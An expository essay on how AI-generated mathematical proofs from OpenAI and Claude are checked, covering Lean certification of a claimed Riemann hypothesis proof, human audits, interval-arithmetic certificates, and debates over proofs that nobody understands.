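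The Clay Institute was more cautious, saying on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts, which OpenAI denies. Copying would not affect whether OpenAI's proof is valid, but it would mean that the two teams' results don't independently support each other. Even without copying, that support is weaker than it looks. Scientific American explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge took the idea of using the outside force from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which OpenAI's agents could also have read.

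### The 722 papers of October

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, too many for a few specialists to examine as closely as they could one famous proof. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. In his Xena Project post of 12 November, Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but he later counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40%. Subtracting the roughly 38 whose code omits the main theorem leaves about 250 papers, so only about a third of the release had code that even stated the paper's main theorem.

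OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, which a human reader can easily overlook. This is a reason to trust the papers with code more than the others. But three retractions out of roughly 400 papers are little help in estimating how many of the rest are wrong, because they reflect only the mistakes found so far.

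When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet worked through all four of his questions for many of the papers with code, though he had no reason to think the proofs would fail. A company can have a model write hundreds of formalizations in parallel, but it can't produce the specialists to compare each one with its paper.

Sometimes a specialist can replace a long proof with one that is easy to check. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that one of the October papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. If his version is right, other number theorists can judge the result without relying on OpenAI's text or code.

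### What human readers found in ten earlier proofs

A smaller set of proofs has a fuller record of human checking. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. One of its models found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean versions. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of individual chapters, one to three per chapter.

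The reviewers used four categories for problems in a proof. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample. A gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An omission is a missing calculation that a reader can fill in without changing the claim. Incomplete verification means the reviewer has not checked a step closely enough to judge it either way. These categories make it harder to mistake "I found no error" for "I checked everything". For example, one reviewer of the first chapter independently recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, but stated that they had not rederived all the estimates behind the theorem.

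Across the 18 reviews, no reported error in a main result has held up under further examination. The most serious reservation concerns Chapter 8, on a conjecture by Eugène Ehrhart about the volume of convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor changes, but another asked for a major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed to verify independently. Neither found a mistake, but Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter as incompletely verified.

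OpenAI's repository also lists a Lean proof without placeholders for the main result of every chapter. A Lean proof cannot skip a step, so if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof could establish Ehrhart's inequality even though the printed argument has gaps. But the repository snapshot dates from 2 August, before the Lean release of 10 August that listed the summer's kernel repairs, so it would be worthwhile to rerun the proofs with the newer kernels.

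Chapter 6 shows how a reviewer can go wrong. It concerns games of many rounds whose players share quantum entanglement, and how fast their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows. One step uses this condition:

(1/(n − |D|)) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, summed over the rounds i outside D

Here W_D means that the players win the rounds in a set D, and the bar over Wᵢ means that they fail to win round i. The condition is therefore that their average chance of failing in one of the remaining rounds is greater than δ. In an early audit, the auditors objected that the argument reversed success and failure. The objection was mathematically plausible, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar from OpenAI's formula. The auditors withdrew the objection once they looked at the typeset page.

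Other mathematicians have supported some of OpenAI's results without checking its proofs. Chapter 7 shows that in a lattice, a regular grid of points in n dimensions, it is hard to find even approximately the closest point to a given point, within a factor of n^(1/400). Song claims in a later paper that the problem is still hard within a much looser factor, n^(1/8−ε), where ε is a small positive number. A problem that is hard within a looser factor is also hard within a stricter one, so if Song is right and the two papers define the problem in the same way, OpenAI's conclusion is correct even if its own proof is wrong.

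The support for Chapter 4 is weaker. OpenAI claims an infinite family of counterexamples to a conjecture by Alain Connes, and independent work by Zhou gives one pair. That pair is enough to refute the conjecture but does not confirm the infinite family. Zhou also disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. This does not make the proof less valid, but it means the proof is not confirmation independent of OpenAI's models.

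The audit has limits. Its authors organised the review project, contributed to the Chapter 6 review and used AI in writing their paper. The 18 documents did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and three of the chapters have only one review each. But the reviews record particular steps that people did and did not check, so anyone continuing the work can start with the analysis in Chapter 8.

### The Riemann hypothesis, test by test

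The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

for complex numbers s whose real part is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the best simple estimate, and if Riemann was right, it strays as little as possible.

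On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean library that he said proved the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. He did not publish a written proof. News reports often said the written argument was 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge later called that figure a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

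The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, going through Buzzard's four questions in order. The first was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that put it there more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's proof. In ordinary language, the hypothesis in Mathlib is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The mention of 1 is a technicality, needed because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean has to return something for every input.

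For the second question, dozens of people compiled the library, and all got the same exported proof. For the third, the community wrote a short file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both found that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. For the fourth, several kernels checked the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these tests and kept a public log. The table shows the log's state on 22 November, as reported by HeadTopics, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

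| Test | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors |
| Rebuild on a machine with no network and compare the exports | A corrupted or doctored build | All 61.5 billion bytes identical |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Hidden assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the five theorems with their intended statements | Proof of a different theorem | All five match |
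| Run nanoda on the full export | A bug in the official kernel | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Run con-leche on the full export | The same, and a flaw in Lean's logic | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Run lean4lean on every file | A bug in the official kernel | Accepted; five files needed a higher computing limit |
| Run the official kernel on every file | An invalid step | Accepted |
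| Run the official kernel on the full export | An error that appears only when the parts are combined | Still running |

Sutherland also tested whether the library's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good check on the definition, because a subtly wrong version of the hypothesis would probably not imply those statements.

In their joint statement, the communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to the log, Sutherland's run of that kernel on the full export still had not finished a day later. Someone else may have completed a run, or the communities may have meant the file-by-file check. The discrepancy matters little to the verdict because two other kernels had already accepted the whole export.

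Claude models also wrote con-leche, so the same family of AI helped produce both the proof and one of its checkers. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel have other authors. The Riemann proof could be invalid only if all these programs accepted the same mistake.

Having several kernels was particularly important here because most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody would have been suspicious of the conclusion even if the proof had been wrong. By contrast, when Kumar's code "disproved" the Collatz conjecture in July, the surprising result gave people a reason to look for a bug.

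The five certified theorems also include a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study sets of primes, such as those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the result does not cover other families of L-functions, so Alpöge has not proved every version of the hypothesis.

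The certification does not cover how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. That account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He says he set the direction of the research and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. By his account, Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He says in a footnote that his description of Claude's parts of the argument relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

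The admission makes his account more believable as an honest recollection but less useful as a guide to the proof. Outsiders would need the full record of the work to check how much Claude contributed, though that question is separate from whether the theorem is true.

People have started to work out a readable argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shown it to colleagues months earlier, according to Understanding AI. If Masullo's proof is correct, it will confirm the hypothesis without relying on Lean.

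The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute has since moved it to a list of "Active problems", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. That page is a machine-written summary that credits the proof to the wrong mathematician, so the change of status needs a better source.

### A blow-up with no outside force

Alpöge posted a second result on 20 November, this time with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. In their 79-page paper, they claim that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. If the result is right and meets Clay's other conditions, at least one of statements A and B is false. OpenAI's proof does not settle either statement.

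One key step depends on a file of numerical data that the authors did not release with the paper. The paper says the file will follow. Hindustan Times reported in late November that nobody outside the team had checked the result. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* says the two authors published before the final edit because they feared someone else would publish first.

A theorem about exact solutions can depend on numerical data, because an approximate calculation can prove that an exact solution exists. Take the equation x² − 2 = 0. At x = 1.41 the left side is −0.0119, and at x = 1.42 it is 0.0164. The curve has no jumps, so it must cross zero between those two points. This proves that a solution exists and locates it to within 0.01, without giving its exact value.

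The argument only works if the signs are right, and rounding can make them wrong. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396. A computer that keeps three digits would round this to 2.00, which would make 1.414 look like an exact solution. Interval arithmetic avoids this mistake by storing a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The square of 1.414 then becomes the interval from 1.99 to 2.00, and subtracting 2 leaves the interval from −0.01 to 0. The true value is in this interval, but so is zero, so the calculation has not established the sign and the user has to repeat it with more digits.

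This method is safe, but the intervals can become too wide to be useful. If the computer has only the bounds 1 and 2 for x, it calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as if they could differ. This extra width builds up in a long calculation, and much of the skill in rigorous numerics is arranging the formulas to keep it small.

Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian used the method on the Riemann hypothesis itself, confirming in 2021 that trillions of zeros of the zeta function lie on the predicted line. Along that line, the zeta function can be converted into a function with real values, and each change of sign proves that there is a zero, as in the example with x² − 2. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to a given height. If the number of sign changes equals that total, no zeros up to that height lie off the line. This is a rigorous proof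 for the zeros it covers, but there are infinitely many others.

A change of sign is no help with a differential equation, because the unknown is an entire flow instead of a single number. Mathematicians instead look for a correction rule that leaves an exact solution unchanged and brings everything else nearby closer to it. The square root of 2 can illustrate this too. Let

T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.8

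T leaves x unchanged only if x² = 2. It takes any number between 1.41 and 1.42 to a number between 1.4141 and 1.4143, which is inside the original range. It also brings any two numbers in that range at least 70 times closer together. Applying T repeatedly therefore closes in on a single number that T leaves unchanged, and that number must be an exact solution. This is an instance of Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions as well as numbers.

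For a differential equation, the computer first finds an approximate solution by ordinary methods. Nobody has to trust this step, since a bad approximation will simply fail the later test. The mathematicians then design a correction rule and prove two bounds, usually with interval arithmetic. The first, Y, is the furthest that the rule can move the approximate solution. The second, Z, is the factor by which the rule shrinks distances between flows within some radius r of the approximation. If Z is less than 1 and

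Y + Zr ≤ r,

then the rule never takes a flow outside that radius, and Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one true solution inside it. A computer can store only finitely many of the numbers that describe a flow, so the authors also have to prove on paper that the part it leaves out is small enough.

A blow-up is also hard to compute because no computer can follow a flow until its speed is infinite. One common approach is to zoom in on the developing singularity at the same rate as it shrinks. If the flow keeps its shape, the magnified picture doesn't change and all its speeds are finite. The mathematicians can then use the correction rule to prove that a true solution of the magnified equations exists near the computed one, and convert that solution back into a blow-up of the original fluid.

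In a proof of this kind, the data file is a certificate that typically contains the approximate solution, and often some of the bounds, so a reader can recalculate the inequality. Until Buckmaster and Alpöge release their data file, specialists can check whether the paper's inequalities would imply a blow-up, but not whether the inequalities hold. Specialists could try to compute an approximate solution themselves, but that may well be the most laborious part of the work, as finding the factors was for Cole.

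Even with the file, readers will have to trust the program that evaluates the intervals, and a mistake in its rounding could undermine the proof. They can guard against this by writing a second program and comparing the results. They could also have Lean check the arithmetic, but its kernel is slow at long numerical calculations. Lean's `native_decide` command is faster, but it would again require readers to trust a compiled program, and Trail of Bits used it in a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

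## Is a proof enough if nobody understands it?

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had read the whole argument, not even Alpöge. Mathematicians have disagreed about such proofs since the 1970s, when a computer first carried out part of a famous proof that no person could repeat by hand. Some doubted that such a proof could establish a theorem in the usual way. Others accepted the theorem but complained that they had learned little from the proof, which was also the main complaint about Alpöge's proof in 2026.

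### Two proofs with too many cases

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted two proofs of it in the late nineteenth century, and each was found to be wrong eleven years later, as Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues recount in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*.

One of these, by Alfred Kempe, contained the idea that eventually worked. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Every flat map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has only three, merging it into one of them gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is free for it and the map didn't need five. Kempe handled four neighbours with a cleverer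 recolouring, but his argument for five was wrong.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a long list of larger arrangements of countries. They showed by hand that a smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one arrangement on the list. A computer then showed, one arrangement at a time, that such a map cannot contain any of them, so no such map exists. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the length of the list as 1,936. Mathematicians could follow the plan but had to trust the computer for the cases. In the 1990s another team found a list of 633 arrangements and wrote new programs to test them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a complete proof that the proof assistant Coq had checked.

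The Kepler conjecture had a similar history. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with very large calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but The Indian Express notes that they could not certify it as a whole.

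Hales responded with the Flyspeck project, which used proof assistants to check every step and finished in 2014. Yu and Jia estimate that the resulting proof has about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At a thousand steps an hour, a person would need centuries to read it. Flyspeck removed the referees' doubt about correctness, but anyone who wants to know why the pyramid is best still has to read Hales's written argument.

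### Does relying on a computer make mathematics empirical?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians count as a proof. On his account, a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through and check it. Appel and Haken's proof has a gap where the computer did the work, and mathematicians fill the gap with evidence that the program and the machine are reliable. That evidence comes from experience, like the evidence that a thermometer is accurate. Tymoczko concluded that people know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment.

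Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician whose colleagues come to trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have better evidence that computers are reliable. The story fits a language model that announces a theorem without a proof, but it fits a Lean proof less well, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

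The philosopher Paul Teller soon replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and has no bearing on whether it is one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians already depended on experience whenever they trusted a long calculation, so relying on a computer was not new in kind.

Tyler Burge (1998) gave a more general reply. He distinguished between what a person needs to receive knowledge and what justifies it. A student needs working eyes to read Euclid, but eyesight is not a premise of Euclid's proofs. Burge held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement from an apparently rational source unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that they can rely on computers in the same way. If so, the knowledge they gain from a computer proof need not be empirical.

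The certified Riemann proof is a good test of both views. The evidence for it is much what Tymoczko would expect. People rebuilt the library on separate machines, compared the files and ran kernels written by different people. Relying on these kernels means assuming, as Hindustan Times does, that they are unlikely to share a bug. That is a judgment about how software tends to fail, and the Collatz "disproof" had shown that two kernels can fail together. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof, according to Hindustan Times. The Kepler referees said almost exactly the same about Hales's proof.

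Burge's argument works better for a routine calculation on a machine that nobody is trying to fool. The entitlement he describes lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and the kernel bugs of summer 2026 were such a reason. Anyone who then regains confidence by running more kernels is relying on empirical evidence.

But this evidence concerns whether a valid proof exists. If one does, the theorem follows from the axioms regardless of any machine's output. Proofs that people can read and check carry a similar risk, as Bayer and colleagues show with a theorem about complex functions that Noel Baker published in 1970. About fifty years later, another mathematician noticed a flaw in the proof. A key step relied on a false statement, which a proof checker would not have accepted without a proof. No one could repair the proof by Baker's method, and the result is now an open question.

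So relying on a computer introduces an empirical element, but it doesn't make the theorem less reliable than an ordinary published one. If someone has checked the statement and several independent kernels accept the proof, an error is probably less likely than in most journal articles.

### Acceptance as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem when it holds up as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. In their view, this confidence had never come from formal derivations, which mathematicians hardly ever write. They objected to the plan to prove computer programs correct because the proofs would be too long and tedious for anyone to want to read. Such proofs would never go through the same process, they argued, and so would not deserve the same confidence.

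Efim Zelmanov, a Fields medallist, takes a similar view in his part of the article by Bayer and colleagues. He ends with a statement he calls controversial, that in practice a proof is whatever all mathematicians consider to be one. In the same article, Dierk Schleicher contrasts the textbook definition of a proof, a sequence of deductions by formal rules, with the working definition, a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader.

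Baker's theorem is a problem for De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument because it had gone through the process they describe. For decades other mathematicians cited it, built on it and adapted its faulty method to new problems without seeing the flaw. Events in 2026 also count against their prediction about long formal proofs. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said there seemed to be a consensus that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was correct, because its Lean code compiled. Mathematicians were still struggling to read the paper at the time.

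People still did much of the work that made the Riemann certificate trustworthy. Mathlib's maintainers had agreed on the definitions, several programmers had written kernels, and others had tried to break them. This work went into the checker and the statement, so it can support many later proofs. OpenAI's October papers benefit from the same kernels, but most of their statements have not had comparable scrutiny.

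### What understanding adds

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding and that proving theorems is only part of this. He drew on his experience in the 1970s, when he proved many results about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, and wrote them up in a style that few people could absorb. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because they thought Thurston was solving its remaining problems. He didn't believe the subject was exhausted. In his next field he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and other people built on his work.

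A proof that people understand can supply methods for other problems. Alpöge started from Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result and could adapt it because he understood why it worked. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis already lets number theorists drop the condition from the many theorems they have proved that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". But the certified result covers only some of the functions for which mathematicians expect a similar statement to hold. To extend it to the others, someone has to find out which parts of the argument carry over.

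Understanding also helps people see which assumptions matter. OpenAI's Lean proof, for instance, doesn't show whether its Navier–Stokes blow-up needs the outside force. Lean can flag an assumption that a proof never uses, but a proof may use an assumption that the theorem doesn't need. Gómez-Serrano similarly complained that OpenAI's paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

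Understanding a proof also helps people notice that they have asked the wrong question. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so he rejects the idea that mathematicians could hand over answers without the reasons. For example, an engineer might ask whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Based on OpenAI's theorem, the answer would be yes, but it would mislead the engineer if the question was about fluids with no external force acting on them.

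Trying to prove a theorem can be useful even when the attempt fails. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote down the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and took the differences between neighbours, which gave 1, 7, 19, 37. The differences between those were 6, 12, 18, and the next differences were all 6. He found that repeating this process with nth powers always leads to a constant row, with the value n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials better when he met them later.

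Yu and Jia worry that it may be impossible to understand AI proofs in this way. Long human proofs usually break down into a few main ideas, but machine-generated ones often have little visible structure, and logicians have shown that some theorems have no short proof within a given system. Yu and Jia propose that every proof should come with at least one simplified version that fits the reader's time and ability, though they accept this may be impossible for some. Early evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. Radziwiłł says he has condensed one of OpenAI's long arguments, and Alpöge expects most of his own argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

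### The dispute of 2026

Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Gómez-Serrano said that it was "not written for humans" but might help the field after serious rewriting. Neither argued that the proof was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, whose work on the problem OpenAI had overtaken, called the paper terribly written. He also admitted that his own preliminary results were not well written because he had rushed them out in response. Some of the difficulty therefore came from haste rather than from anything inherent in AI proofs, and rewriting can fix that part.

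*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Maynard and Zelmanov. They describe solving problems as a tool for reaching "conceptual understanding and insight", and warn that companies may undermine this purpose by using famous problems as benchmarks. In the past, a solution led to years of talks and simplifications, and eventually to a textbook account for students. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" before any of this happens. They also object that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

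Thurston's experience with foliations is a precedent for this fear, since people left the field while it still had many open questions. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had already "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt. The declaration gives no evidence of lasting damage, and in September 2026 it was too early for any. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* compares the medallists' worries to earlier ones about ball-point pens and calculators, which came to little. But OpenAI's agents chose the steps as well as carrying them out, which a calculator doesn't do.

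Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. In his view, some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means, others have the opposite priority, and mathematics has benefited from both. He thought the declaration implied that the first attitude was wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they do not fully understand, and argues that building on verified machine proofs gives them more tools. He also compares famous open problems to finding longitude at sea, once a major scientific challenge that any GPS receiver now solves. His first point is sound, but when a mathematician borrows a theorem from a colleague,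 someone usually understands the proof and can say how far the method extends. The comparison with longitude only works for people who, like navigators, want just the answer, whereas Maynard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but criticises the medallists for sparing their own institutions. He argues that departments and journals have for decades rewarded people for producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student in Bonn who opposes the use of language models, concludes from Thurston's essay that mathematicians should earn credit for improving human understanding. Doğan and Ng are probably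 right that the rewards have to change, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining a machine's proof currently gets less credit than one who publishes a new theorem.

"Proof digestion" means turning a correct but unreadable proof into something people can learn from and use. Terence Tao has suggested creating libraries of rough machine proofs that people refine into better ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He compares AI to cars on streets built for pedestrians, and would rather build separate roads, such as these libraries, than adapt the cars to narrow streets by training models to imitate journal papers. He also notes that researchers who find a proof slowly gain expertise and learn which approaches fail, while an AI system can reach the result without passing any of this on. Digestion could recover the ideas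 in a finished proof, but probably not the lessons of failed attempts unless developers also release records of those attempts.

In response to the criticism, OpenAI set up an independent mathematics advisory group on 21 September to help review and explain its results. Martin Hairer, one of the medallists who had signed the declaration, joined it. The group has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues new results, so it can help people understand them but can't prevent a backlog.

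The Riemann proof divided number theorists again in November. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH [the Riemann hypothesis] can begin." Calegari borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the book containing the proof but never claimed to be its author in the usual sense.

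### The Clay Institute's prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide whether a certified proof that nobody fully understands deserves a million dollars. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) set three conditions before it will consider a solution. The solution must have appeared in an outlet that meets the institute's standards, at least two years must have passed since publication, and the solution must have "general acceptance in the global mathematics community".

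None of the conditions mentions understanding. When the institute adopted these rules, it could assume that mathematicians would accept a proof only after some of them had understood it. Alpöge's proof came close to acceptance within days if acceptance just means believing the result, but acceptance could take years if it requires specialists to understand the argument.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded a prize for only one Millennium problem so far, and it did so after other mathematicians had understood the proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Several teams spent years writing out the details before the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he declined it.

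Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By December no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof, so the two-year wait had probably not begun.

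## How is a physicist's derivation checked when it is not a proof?

Physicists rely on many results that nobody has proved in the mathematician's sense. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) writes that most conclusions in theoretical physics come from arguments that physicists trust because they are coherent, different calculations agree, and ultimately they account for experiments.

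The gap between what physicists trust and what has been proved is widest in quantum field theory, which describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. A proof has to start from a definition of its subject, and mathematicians don't have a complete definition of the realistic theories. A large part of another of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems is to construct a Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory that describes the nuclear forces.

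Physicists usually begin by assuming that the particles don't interact, then add corrections in powers of a number that measures the interaction's strength. Some corrections are infinite, and physicists absorb these into the measured masses and charges. They generally expect that the full series would not add up to a finite answer, so they stop after a few terms and estimate the error. When the interaction is strong, even the first few terms are useless, so physicists argue from symmetry and consistency instead.

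Some predictions made this way, such as the strength of the electron's magnetism, agree extremely well with experiment. Those experiments test the assumptions and the derivation together. Where there is no experiment, physicists have to check the derivation on its own.

### What the usual checks catch

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have the same dimensions | A missing mass or length | A wrong sign or a missing factor of 2 |
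| The formula gives the known answer in a special case | A wrong term that matters in that case | A wrong term that vanishes in that case |
| The result respects symmetries and conservation laws | An answer that depends on the choice of axes, or creates energy | A wrong factor that multiplies the whole answer |
| Probabilities sum to one | A forgotten outcome | Too much probability for one outcome and too little for another |
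| Numerical evaluation agrees with the formula | A slip in the algebra | A wrong starting equation, or a failure at values nobody tried |
| A second derivation gives the same result | A mistake peculiar to one method | An assumption that both derivations share |

Particle physicists often weaken the dimensional check by choosing units in which the speed of light equals 1. Leaving out a factor of the speed of light then doesn't change the dimensions.

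A short example shows why one check is not enough. A beam of quantum particles moves at speed v₁ towards a sudden drop in potential energy, beyond which the particles move at a higher speed v₂. A ball would always carry on over the edge, but a quantum particle has some chance of bouncing back. Suppose a student solves the wave equation and writes down these probabilities of reflection and transmission:

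R = (v₁ − v₂)²/(v₁ + v₂)²  and  T = 4v₁²/(v₁ + v₂)²

The dimensions are right, because the units of speed cancel. The formulas are also right when there is no drop, since v₁ = v₂ gives R = 0 and T = 1, so every particle carries on. But if the speed doubles from 1 to 2, R is 1/9 and T is 4/9, so 4/9 of the particles are unaccounted for. The student has compared the density of particles on the two sides of the drop. To compare how many pass per second, the student must also multiply by v₂/v₁, which gives T = 8/9.

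This check worked because the student calculated R and T separately. If the student had obtained T by subtracting R from 1, the probabilities would sum to 1 even if R were wrong. A second derivation has the same weakness if it shares steps with the first.

### An error that went unnoticed for twenty years

Some physics papers contain complete mathematical arguments, which a proof assistant can check like any other theorem. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to check a widely cited 2006 paper this way. He expected a routine exercise and chose the paper partly because he thought an error was unlikely.

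The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, with two complex components at each point in space. A popular extension adds a second field of the same kind. The potential energy V of the two fields must have a lower limit, or the fields could go on releasing energy forever. Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a criterion for whether V has such a limit in their 2006 paper.

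The potential has a quadratic part and a quartic part, and the quartic part grows faster as the fields get larger. The criterion considers each direction in the space of field values. It requires the quartic part to be positive in that direction, or else to be zero while the quadratic part is not negative. Tooby-Smith found that a potential can meet this criterion and still have no lower limit. His counterexample is

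V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two fields and Im takes the imaginary part. The quartic part is zero only when the fields are equal, and then the quadratic part is zero as well, so the criterion is met. Now set the second component of both fields to zero, and let the first components be R and R − i. The product Φ₁†Φ₂ is R² − iR, with imaginary part −R, and the two fields differ by 1 in size. So V = −2R + 1, which falls without limit as R grows.

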